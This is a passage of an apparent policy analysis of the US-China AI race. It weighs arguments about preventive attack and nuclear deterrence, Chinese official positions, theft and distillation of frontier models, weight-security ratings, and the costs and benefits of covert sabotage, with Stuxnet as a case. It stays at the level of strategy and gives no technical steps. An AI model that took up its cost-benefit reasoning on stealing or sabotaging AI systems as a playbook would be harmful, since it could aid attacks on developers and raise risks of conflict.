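Hendrycks and Khoja's essay, published in the same month as Fearon's chapter, replies to other critics and does not mention Fearon, but it partly answers him. They write that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether". They list missile defences, drones and cyberweapons as possible "superweapons", but think the leader's ability to produce new breakthroughs faster than its rivals matters more than any one of them. On this view, each of Fearon's countermeasures might work against the weapon it was meant for, but the defender could still lose because the leader would keep finding ways around them.

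Hendrycks and Khoja argue at greater length that a small lead could become a large one. Delaney and Peter Wildeford had questioned this claim, pointing out that the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with automated research could expand its research enough to leave its rivals far behind. They add that most frontier AI companies are planning for this kind of recursive improvement, and that states cannot stake their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

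Fearon's objection applies even if the lead grows large, because it concerns whether technological superiority would let the leader remove its rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that this is possible but don't explain how an attacker would find every submarine or test its plan. Fearon has the stronger case on whether the leader could attack safely. But his "not likely" still allows a small probability that it could, and a government responsible for national survival may act on that.

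Fearon objects to planning around unlimited possibilities. He argues that if AGI might do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational course would be to destroy all AI work everywhere. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that people can know the limits of what superintelligence could do. They suggest that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

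This dispute also affects how much weight to give the formal models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the runner-up a payoff of almost nothing because it assumes the runner-up has no credible second strike. If Fearon is right, the runner-up keeps its deterrent, and waiting is worth far more to it than in the model.

### Why belief may matter more than fact

Governments would have to decide whether to act before anyone knew who was right, so Mueller argues that stability depends less on the pace of progress and the real consequences of AGI than on what leaders believe about them. Those beliefs could be about more than nuclear forces. Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts attribute to AGI: irresistible military force, invulnerability to attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's political system.

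Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to oversell AGI to an insecure rival. The leading state's government may find this difficult, because companies get more attention and want to attract investment. American leaders have sometimes made it harder. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote as part of the American race narrative. A Chinese official who distrusted Washington could take it as a statement of intent.

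Scepticism could make an early attack less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters were wrong, Beijing might recognise the danger late and have little time to negotiate. Delaney thinks very fast progress could take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. China would probably have both a reason and the time to respond if progress took months or years.

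### Kreps on the ambiguous period

Sarah Kreps argues that the years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival. In this "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important may be coming but cannot tell how far a rival has progressed or what it intends. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles because it lies in data, code and private computing clusters. Kreps compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

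Kreps's remedy is to develop AGI quickly, and openly enough for rivals to follow one another's progress, for instance by publishing evaluations and data on computing power and energy use. AGI could then help governments foresee how a rival might interpret their actions. Kreps acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up alone, and that China might prefer secrecy.

The case for quick, open development seems to depend more on openness than on speed. Kreps is worried about what Fearon's 1995 article calls hidden information, but the fear of domination is a commitment problem. Quick, open development might clear up misunderstandings, but it would not make the leader's promises of restraint credible, and it would leave less time to renegotiate as power shifted. Brundage objects to speed itself, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety.

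Uncertainty can also restrain states. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect that doubt about the size and durability of a lead will discourage dramatic attempts to exploit it. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but shorter forecasts are now common. If they are right, the ambiguous period will be brief whatever governments do, and governments may already be well into it.

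### The Manhattan Trap

If governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive, racing for it also endangers the state in the lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this argument against proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Without trying to prove either assumption, Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a rival has good reason to see the American project as a threat to its existence and to attack it.

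The leader might avoid provoking an attack in three ways. First, its rival might not grasp what superintelligence meant, but then the rival would not be racing, and the leader would lose its own reason to race. Second, the leader might hide the project, which would be hard given the energy, supply chains and people involved. Third, the rival might think it could still win, but only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Weak security may let the rival keep pace by stealing the leader's work, but stronger security gives it more reason to attack.

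The trap applies only to those who accept both assumptions. Fearon rejects the first, and if nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, states have much less reason to race for domination or to attack to prevent it. Even a rival that feared losing its deterrent later might still decide not to attack, because it would face nuclear retaliation now. Katzke and Futerman answer that the rival might expect to keep a limited strike from growing into a nuclear war. They also cite a war game in which players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict, but that is weak evidence because the players faced no real consequences.

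Racing might create the competitor that was meant to justify it because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, one state's decision to race can convince another that it must race too to avoid being dominated.

### What Chinese officials have said

Whether any of this applies to China depends on what its leaders believe. In public, they talk mostly about putting AI to use. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued AI Plus, a directive on adopting AI across the economy. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes the directive as part of the same strategic roadmap.

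In his July 2026 *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) introduced AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies whose benefits came from wide use. He called for AI to remain "always under human control" and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The second remark suggests unease about one country's dominance, though Xi was also presenting China as a partner to developing countries. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*).

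Trump and Xi use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so Xi's agreement to use the term does not show that Beijing expects machines to surpass people. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on the term in September 2026, along with a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, according to *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026).

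Silence about AGI is also hard to interpret. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese specialist Gong Ke says that the AI Plus document does not mention AGI. Gong concludes only that the government puts more emphasis on spreading AI through production and daily life, not that it fails to understand AGI's importance. Such a government might think that a country can gain more by using good AI widely than by reaching AGI first and using it narrowly. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* questions whether wide adoption will bring lasting productivity gains. If it does not, an American lead at the frontier might look more threatening to Beijing.

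### What outside analysts infer

Several analysts outside China conclude that Beijing is not racing to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes a Chinese strategy built around long-term development, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts China's several parallel races with an American obsession with AGI. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

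The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. It describes China's leaders as considering AGI both attainable and necessary, and as pursuing it alongside wide adoption of AI. Part of its evidence is a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence is the ultimate goal. The statement is evidence of ambition at a leading company, but Wu has commercial reasons to talk this way and does not speak for the Party.

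Terminology may explain part of the difference. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Beijing is still exploring AGI, and the idea is gaining influence from below, among developers short of computing power. American laboratories mostly expect to reach AGI through software that improves itself. Chinese laboratories may be doing work that Americans would see as a step towards AGI without describing it that way, so counting mentions of "AGI" in official documents could understate their interest.

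Beijing's policy on its best models may be more informative. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop releasing model weights, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. There were also public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Such restrictions would suggest that the government had begun to treat frontier AI as a strategic asset, although they could also be a response to American controls.

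A state can decline to race and still fear the winner. Beijing may have chosen wide adoption partly because it lacks the chips to compete at the frontier, and it may expect to remain safe as a fast follower. That expectation would depend on keeping its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman point out that Chinese strategists put particular weight on mutual vulnerability between nuclear powers. Signs that American AI could track Chinese submarines and mobile launchers might therefore alarm Beijing more than an announcement that an American laboratory had reached AGI.

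## Espionage: closing the gap by theft

A fast follower needs a steady supply of the leader's work. Publications and products provide some of it, and spies can provide more. Theft is probably the lagging state's most attractive covert move because, unlike sabotage, it improves the state's own AI. Being caught stealing also tends to bring milder consequences than being caught at sabotage. Almost every capable government spies, including the victims, and governments have rarely gone to war over stolen secrets.

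Even very large campaigns can come to seem ordinary. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day into government networks in 2024, and 2.63 million a day in 2025. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, recalls that officials and chipmakers in Taiwan mentioned the first figure calmly. A group of Chinese contractors whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army operated from 2018 until June 2026, targeting NASA and the US Senate, among others. The US Justice Department seized the group's internet domains in August.

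If the victim's response would be mild, a theft can be worth attempting even when discovery is certain. In the earlier sabotage example, the operation had an expected benefit of 0.23 and used resources worth 0.05. Exposure would have brought a further loss of 2, so the operation made sense only if exposure was unlikely. Suppose a theft brings the same benefit for the same resources, but exposure brings a loss of only 0.15, from sanctions and embarrassment. The total loss is then at most 0.20, which is less than the benefit. The thief may worry more about losing its access, since a victim that discovers one theft will try to prevent the next.

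### What there is to steal

A state that steals a model's weights can run the model without the owner's restrictions, adapt it by further training, and use its answers to train other models. But the weights do not reveal how the developer produced them, and they lose much of their value once the leader has a better model.

Research methods may be worth more in the long run. A technique that halves the cost of training helps with every later model, so a rival that steals it can make faster progress of its own. Methods are also hard to guard, because researchers must know them to do their jobs. Some of what researchers know, such as which promising ideas failed, may never be written down. A rival can get this knowledge by hiring researchers, which is usually legal, or by funding their work. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports that in September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic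 security service, described a China-linked institution that had paid for academic research on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. MI5 suggested that over 100 researchers might have helped without knowing it.

Stolen designs for chips and datacentres can save a state years of engineering, but chip designs are of limited use if its factories cannot make the chips. The best-known American prosecution for AI theft involved such designs. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, and prosecutors later put the total at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking that links them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer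 booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, whose documents indicated that it planned to reproduce Google's computing platform and improve it for China's needs.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) but let the trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The United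 States then sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

The case is weak evidence of a campaign by the Chinese state, but stronger evidence that a state can benefit from theft without directing it. The engineer was building a business in China, so he had his own reasons to take what a country short of chips would want. If the theft really was feeble, the fact that the copying went on for a year suggests that the defences of the time were weak too.

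### Distillation and the September 2026 accusation

A developer can distil a rival's model without access to its weights, using only answers that any customer can get. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models. According to AsiaOne, distillation attracts Chinese developers short of computing power because one expensive answer can stay useful for a long time.

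Distillation is common worldwide and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but breaking those terms is not the same as stealing a file. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies were lobbying rather than suing because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough. The US government objects mainly to scale and concealment. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, praised "legitimate AI distillation" in July and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind.

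In February, Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts (cited in Lawfare). On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from leading American models since 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

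The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also accused DeepSeek of using distillation to produce training data for its R1 model, so in their view its claim to have needed very little computing power was false. If they are right about DeepSeek, one of the best-known examples of Chinese efficiency depended partly on American spending.

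Chinese officials have both denied the accusations and defended the practice. After the July dispute over Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry said that the American claims lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American releases and Chinese ones (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). At talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Beijing also rejected the September advisory (Associated Press, 2026).

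The short interval is a weak defence. Moonshot allegedly used the American model's answers in the later stages of training, so it could have done most of the work on its own model before the American one came out. The ministry's point about American companies is stronger, because Kratsios also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses. The two governments disagree more about how openly a company must behave when it distils a competitor's model than about the technique itself.

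The extent of the Chinese state's involvement is also unclear. Officials' awareness of distillation does not show that they direct it, and Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distil American models. The state still benefits. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

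It is also unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If China falls further behind as American companies get better at blocking distillation, that would support Washington's view, although new chip restrictions arrived at about the same time and could also widen the gap. Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on the leader. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work. In April Kratsios predicted that models built this way would hold up less well as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

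### What theft cannot supply

A stolen model is a copy of what the leader had on the day of the theft, and the leader keeps improving its models. Suppose a state that advances at 60 percent of the leader's pace steals the leader's current model and can use it at once. The gap falls to zero, but over the next year the leader makes 12 months of progress while the thief makes the equivalent of 7.2. The thief is then behind by 4.8 months of progress at the leader's pace. More generally, a thief that advances at a fraction r of the leader's pace is (1 − r) × t months behind after t months.

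The theft was still worthwhile. Without it, the state would have started six months behind and finished the year 10.8 months behind. The theft removed the original six-month gap but did not change the difference in pace. A delay in using the stolen model reduces the benefit. If the state needs two months to get the model running, it begins two months behind and finishes the year six months behind.

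Repeated access changes the result much more than a single theft does. A state that steals a new model every three months, and needs two months to put each one to use, is never more than 3.2 months behind. Its own pace hardly matters, because it never relies on its own work for long. A spy who stays in place for years could therefore be far more useful than one spectacular theft.

The assumed pace of 60 percent is only an illustration. Epoch AI estimates that China's lag was roughly steady from 2023 to 2025, so its developers advanced about as fast as American ones, with whatever help they got from distillation and theft. If China could keep up that pace unaided, it would need to steal only once to catch up and stay level, but if it kept pace only by copying, it would fall further behind once the copying stopped. The history of the gap is not enough to determine which is true.

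A thief's computing power affects how much it can use a stolen model and how fast it can advance afterward. According to UN figures reported in The Korea Daily, the United States has 75 percent of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. If usable chips followed the same ratio, China could run only a fifth as many copies of a stolen model as the United States could. That matters most if the copies do the research. If running so few copies cut the thief's pace to 30 percent of the leader's, it would be 8.4 months behind after a year. If the model instead helped the thief's researchers enough to raise its pace to 80 percent, it would be 2.4 months behind.

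If automation let the leader do three years of work in one, and the thief still did 60 percent as much, the thief would end the year 14.4 months behind, measured at the old pace of progress. Theft is therefore least reliable as a way to catch up when automation is speeding up the leader's work, which is also when a lagging state would be most frightened.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is probably the best historical test of how much time theft can save. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on August 29, 1949, closely followed that design. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the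 Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that it saved about one and a half to three years.

Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants to make plutonium, and it tested its bomb four years after Fuchs described the design. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the scientific work, estimated that uranium seized in defeated Germany had saved about a year, so that uranium was worth a good part of what the spies provided. Soviet leaders also feared that the intelligence might be false, and their physicists spent time checking it. By 1951 they had tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which suggests that they did not depend on the American one for long.

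Chips resemble uranium in this comparison, but weights are more useful than a bomb design because they are the finished product. A state that already had enough chips could be running a stolen model within weeks. The benefit would fade sooner, though, because a four-year-old AI model is of little use in a race, while a bomb built to a 1945 design was still a terrible weapon in 1949.

The discovery of this espionage did not lead to war. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after the Soviet atomic test, when it was too late to keep the secret, and Western governments responded with prosecutions and tighter secrecy. A government that caught a rival copying the weights of a highly advanced model might still have time to stop the rival from using them, and might be tempted to do more than prosecute.

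### How well AI companies protect their models

The standard scale for weight security comes from 2024, when Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a company could probably keep out:

| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
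| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The RAND researchers thought no company could reach level 5 at the time without help from government.

More than two years later, the leading American companies still seem to be around the middle of the scale. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, said this was well below what they needed to keep out China.

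Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders cannot see every defence. But Anthropic had itself said in its August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against them. A determined state could therefore probably steal a leading model. This does not show that any state has done so, though a theft might never become public, because the thief would keep quiet and the victim might not detect it.

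Rosen's proposals for better security include isolating systems from outside networks and limiting what employees can see. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow the development of new models, which is a disadvantage in a race. The delay would hurt the company itself, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on its country. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, concludes that the government should require companies to do more.

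*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes what might follow from weak security. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the leading American model. The theft leads to harsher moves, which it might have been expected to replace. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on China's main AI project, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. China remains behind, partly because it has less computing power.

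The scenario is more useful as a reminder that governments might stop treating theft as ordinary once they believed the stolen model could decide the race. It is not evidence that such a theft will happen or that the United States would respond in this way, because its writers chose each event as a plausible step in a story. They have also revised its timing. In late 2025, they used a new forecasting model to estimate that coding would be fully automated about three years later than they had first thought, but they shortened their forecasts in spring 2026.

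### When stealing is better than stopping the leader

If a lagging state can steal reliably, it has a reason not to sabotage or attack the leader. Sabotage that stopped the leader's work for three months would also set back the models available to steal by about three months, and it might prompt a search that exposed the spies. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to be better at using it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Preventive action would then be counterproductive for Beijing, and espionage would be a priority.

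Mueller offers this as a possibility and does not claim that it is Chinese policy. It works only if the leader cannot gain a decisive strategic advantage during the months when the thief is behind. The thief must also trust that its access will last, and it cannot easily tell whether the leader has a better model that its spies have not reached.

Even a successful fast follower might therefore steal for years before turning to sabotage. As long as each new model is worth stealing, slowing the leader also delays the follower's next chance to steal one. Once the follower expects the next model to make the leader unbeatable, being able to steal later models no longer matters much.

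Stopping the theft could bring that moment forward. In the example of theft every three months, a state that lost access when it was two months behind, and then advanced at 60 percent of the leader's pace, would be 6.8 months behind a year later. It would have more to fear from the leader's progress and would lose less by disrupting it. Katzke and Futerman worry that stronger security could have this effect, though the same defences may also keep out saboteurs. The effect depends on how much of the follower's progress was stolen, since a state that had never relied on theft would have less reason to change its behaviour.

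## Covert sabotage: slowing the leader unseen

A lagging state that can no longer keep up by stealing has more reason to slow the leader down. Covert sabotage lets it try this without openly starting a conflict. If the sabotage works, the leader loses weeks or months and either never establishes who was responsible or blames bad luck.

### What sabotage could damage

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets ranging from laboratories, chip factories and power supplies to the models themselves, researchers and even investors. How long an attack delays the leader depends on the target. A developer whose training run fails loses computing time, but can usually restart from an earlier saved copy. Wrecked equipment takes longer to replace if chips are scarce, while an undamaged datacentre can resume operating once its electricity returns.

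A saboteur could also try to undermine trust in a finished model. A developer that suspects tampering may hold a model back for weeks of checks, even if it finds nothing wrong. James Fearon describes a similar problem for armed forces, which may not know whether they or an enemy caused a system to fail. He thinks this could make both sides slightly more reluctant to start a war. But doubt delays an AI developer only if it suspects something, which a saboteur who wants to stay unnoticed would rather avoid.

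None of this improves the saboteur's own models. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, the lagging state advances at 60 percent of the leader's pace, and sabotage stops the leader's work for three months. The lagging state makes 1.8 months of progress in that time, which cuts the gap to 4.2 months. Four and a half months after the leader resumes work, the gap is back to six months. Without the sabotage it would have been nine by then, so the operation helped, but the lagging state is still falling behind. It gains most if it has a use for the extra time, such as finishing chip factories, protecting its nuclear command systems or negotiating limits on AI.

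### The larger the effect, the harder it is to hide

Mueller notes that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may also achieve less. Large computing clusters break down often, which gives a saboteur a little cover. Suppose a developer normally loses 5 percent of its computing time to faults. Sabotage that took another 1 percent might go unnoticed all year, but the developer would lose less than four days of work. A saboteur who wanted to set the developer back three months in a year would have to take 25 percent of its computing time, and engineers would soon start looking for a cause.

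*The Subversive Trilemma* (Lennart Maschmeyer, 2021) treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which a state secretly exploits weaknesses in an adversary's systems to harm it. Hacking appeals to states because it looks cheaper and safer than force, but the effort of finding a way in and staying hidden limits how quickly an operation works, how much damage it does and how well the saboteur controls the result. Improving one of these usually makes the other two worse.

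The saboteur has to stay hidden at least until the damage occurs. As Maschmeyer explained in Lawfare, a victim that finds the operation earlier can often end it easily, by arresting a spy or repairing the weakness that let a hacker in. A saboteur with poor control over its operation can also do damage it didn't intend. The NotPetya malware, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, spread to many other countries and disrupted companies there, including in Russia.

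Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, which included five major disruptive cyber operations. Russia is a leading cyber power and had years to practise on a much weaker opponent, so it had an unusually good chance of escaping the trilemma. Maschmeyer found that the trade-offs still limited what the operations achieved.

In Lawfare, Jason Healey objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replied there that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and tends to work less well as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, sabotage is badly suited to the situation that would most alarm a lagging state, in which it expects the leader to become unbeatable within months. The lagging state would then need to produce a large effect quickly and on exactly the right target.

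The lagging state could improve its chances by preparing access years in advance. AI systems that find software flaws might also shorten the work, and Maschmeyer's evidence predates them. However, the leader would have such systems too, probably better ones, and could use them to look for intruders.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about sabotage, and base their deterrence proposal partly on its "relative ease". But their options include missile strikes on datacentres, and breaking something openly is much easier than secretly causing a long delay.

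### Whether an operation is worth the risk

Suppose a sabotage operation has a 50 percent chance of delaying the leader by three months and a 40 percent chance of being exposed. Exposure would set the lagging state back four months through retaliation and lost access to chips. The expected delay is 1.5 months for the leader and 1.6 months for the lagging state, so on average the lagging state falls 0.1 month further behind. If the chance of exposure is only 20 percent, the lagging state's expected delay drops to 0.8 month and it gains an average of 0.7 month on the leader. It breaks even when the chance of exposure is 37.5 percent.

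Larger effects are harder to hide, so a more ambitious operation can be a worse bet. If doubling the delay to six months raised the chance of exposure from 20 to 70 percent, the expected gain would fall from 0.7 months to 0.2.

Poor odds of success may not discourage an attacker either. Mueller points out that there is little reason not to try an attack that costs very little. In this example, an operation with a 10 percent chance of success would still be worth attempting if the chance of exposure was below 7.5 percent.

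Sabotage should become harder with repetition. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether repeated sabotage would remain possible, since each side would strengthen its defences and might eventually leave the other with no working methods. Suppose the chance of success starts at 50 percent and falls by ten percentage points with each operation, while the chance of exposure stays at 20 percent. The first three operations would then bring expected gains of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 months. A fourth would lose 0.2, so the saboteur should stop after three, with a total expected gain of 1.2 months.

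The most serious omission from these sums is escalation. They include exposure as a fixed loss of four months, but the leader might respond far more harshly, or mistake the sabotage for the start of an attack. If one exposure in 20 led to a conflict that set the lagging state back another 60 months, the expected gain at a 20 percent chance of exposure would fall from 0.7 month to 0.1. If one exposure in ten did, the state should expect to lose half a month. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a conflict well, and months of AI progress are a poor measure of the harm from a war between nuclear powers. Mueller advises governments to resist clandestine gambits against a serious adversary unless they are confident of the benefit and prepared for exposure.

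The sums also leave out the harm that sabotage can do to the lagging state's own espionage. On the other hand, they give every month the same value. If the leader were about to automate its research, a three-month delay might be worth much more than usual to the lagging state and could justify an operation that fails the simple test.

### Stuxnet and Iran's nuclear programme

Stuxnet, a computer program, is the best-known case of covert sabotage against a strategic technology. According to Segal in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*, it was meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme by damaging the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Morton describes it as the centrepiece of a covert American campaign called Olympic Games. Barnett and Scher attribute the cyberattacks on Iran's programme to the United States and Israel.

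Iran appears to have replaced about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around the end of 2009, according to inspection records, and many analysts blame Stuxnet for most of that loss. In November 2010 Iran's president admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Estimates of the resulting delay to Iran's nuclear programme vary more widely. Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, while sceptics doubted that it lasted more than a few months, because Iran's production of enriched uranium soon recovered.

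The operation stayed secret long enough to do its damage. The program then spread to computers outside Natanz, and a Belarusian security company found it in June 2010. Exposure did not lead to war, but Iranian hackers later attacked American banks, and many analysts regarded the attacks partly as retaliation.

Iran went on to expand its programme, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the attack. An agreement in 2015 did more to limit the programme than Stuxnet had, but the United States left it in 2018. In April 2021, days after another act of sabotage at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, far closer to weapons grade than before. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Stuxnet may have allowed some time for negotiation, but it did not end the programme, and Iran's 2021 announcement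 suggests that sabotage can give its victim a reason to go further.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argues that cyberweapons slightly increase the power of stronger actors over weaker ones, although some observers took Stuxnet as a sign of the opposite. Lindsay argues that the complexity of these weapons makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people usually assume. Lindsay also finds that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is intact. A state that fears the consequences of an open attack has a reason to choose something smaller and deniable.

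That last point fits the United States and China, since neither could attack the other openly without risking nuclear war. The rest of Lindsay's argument is less encouraging for a lagging state, which would be sabotaging a stronger opponent. Breaking into an American AI company might be easier than breaking into Natanz, because the leading companies rate poorly on security against state hackers. But an intruder would still have to cause a long delay without being noticed.

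Stuxnet's own effect is also hard to isolate. In the description of a later talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay calls it one part of two decades of discreet campaigns. Iran also faced sanctions and the killing of several of its nuclear scientists, so a delay in its programme could have had several causes.

Barnett and Scher also cite American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's as precedents. In the Iranian and North Korean cases, the United States was trying to hold back a much weaker state. The German case is closer to the AI race, because the Allies feared, wrongly, that Germany was ahead. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos damaged a plant that supplied the German programme with heavy water. It was working again within months, and American bombers attacked it that November. The Allies had little to fear from exposure because they were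 already at war with Germany, but a lagging state that sabotaged the leader in peacetime would have much more to lose.

### Several companies instead of one plant

In 2009 almost all of Iran's working centrifuges were at Natanz. By contrast, several American companies develop frontier models, and each can use datacentres in different places and keep copies of its weights at more than one site. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of American AI already make it hard to attack effectively.

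If the best company is two months ahead of the second, sabotage that stops it for six months delays the country's best model by only two months. To delay the United States by six months, a saboteur would have to stop every company near the frontier. Suppose there are four, and each operation has a 50 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of exposure, independent of the others. The chance that all four succeed is about 6 percent, while the chance of at least one exposure is 59 percent. If one discovery put all four companies on guard, the chance of stopping them all would be even lower.

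The companies share some suppliers, including the Taiwanese factories that make most advanced chips. A large enough disruption there could slow them all, but it would be very hard to hide. It would also hurt many other countries, as well as Chinese developers who still rely on those chips.

American AI could become a more concentrated target. If the government merged the leading laboratories into one national project, or if one company automated its research and left the others far behind, a single operation could do much more harm. A lagging state might then also have a stronger reason to attack.

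### When a lagging state might accept damage to both sides

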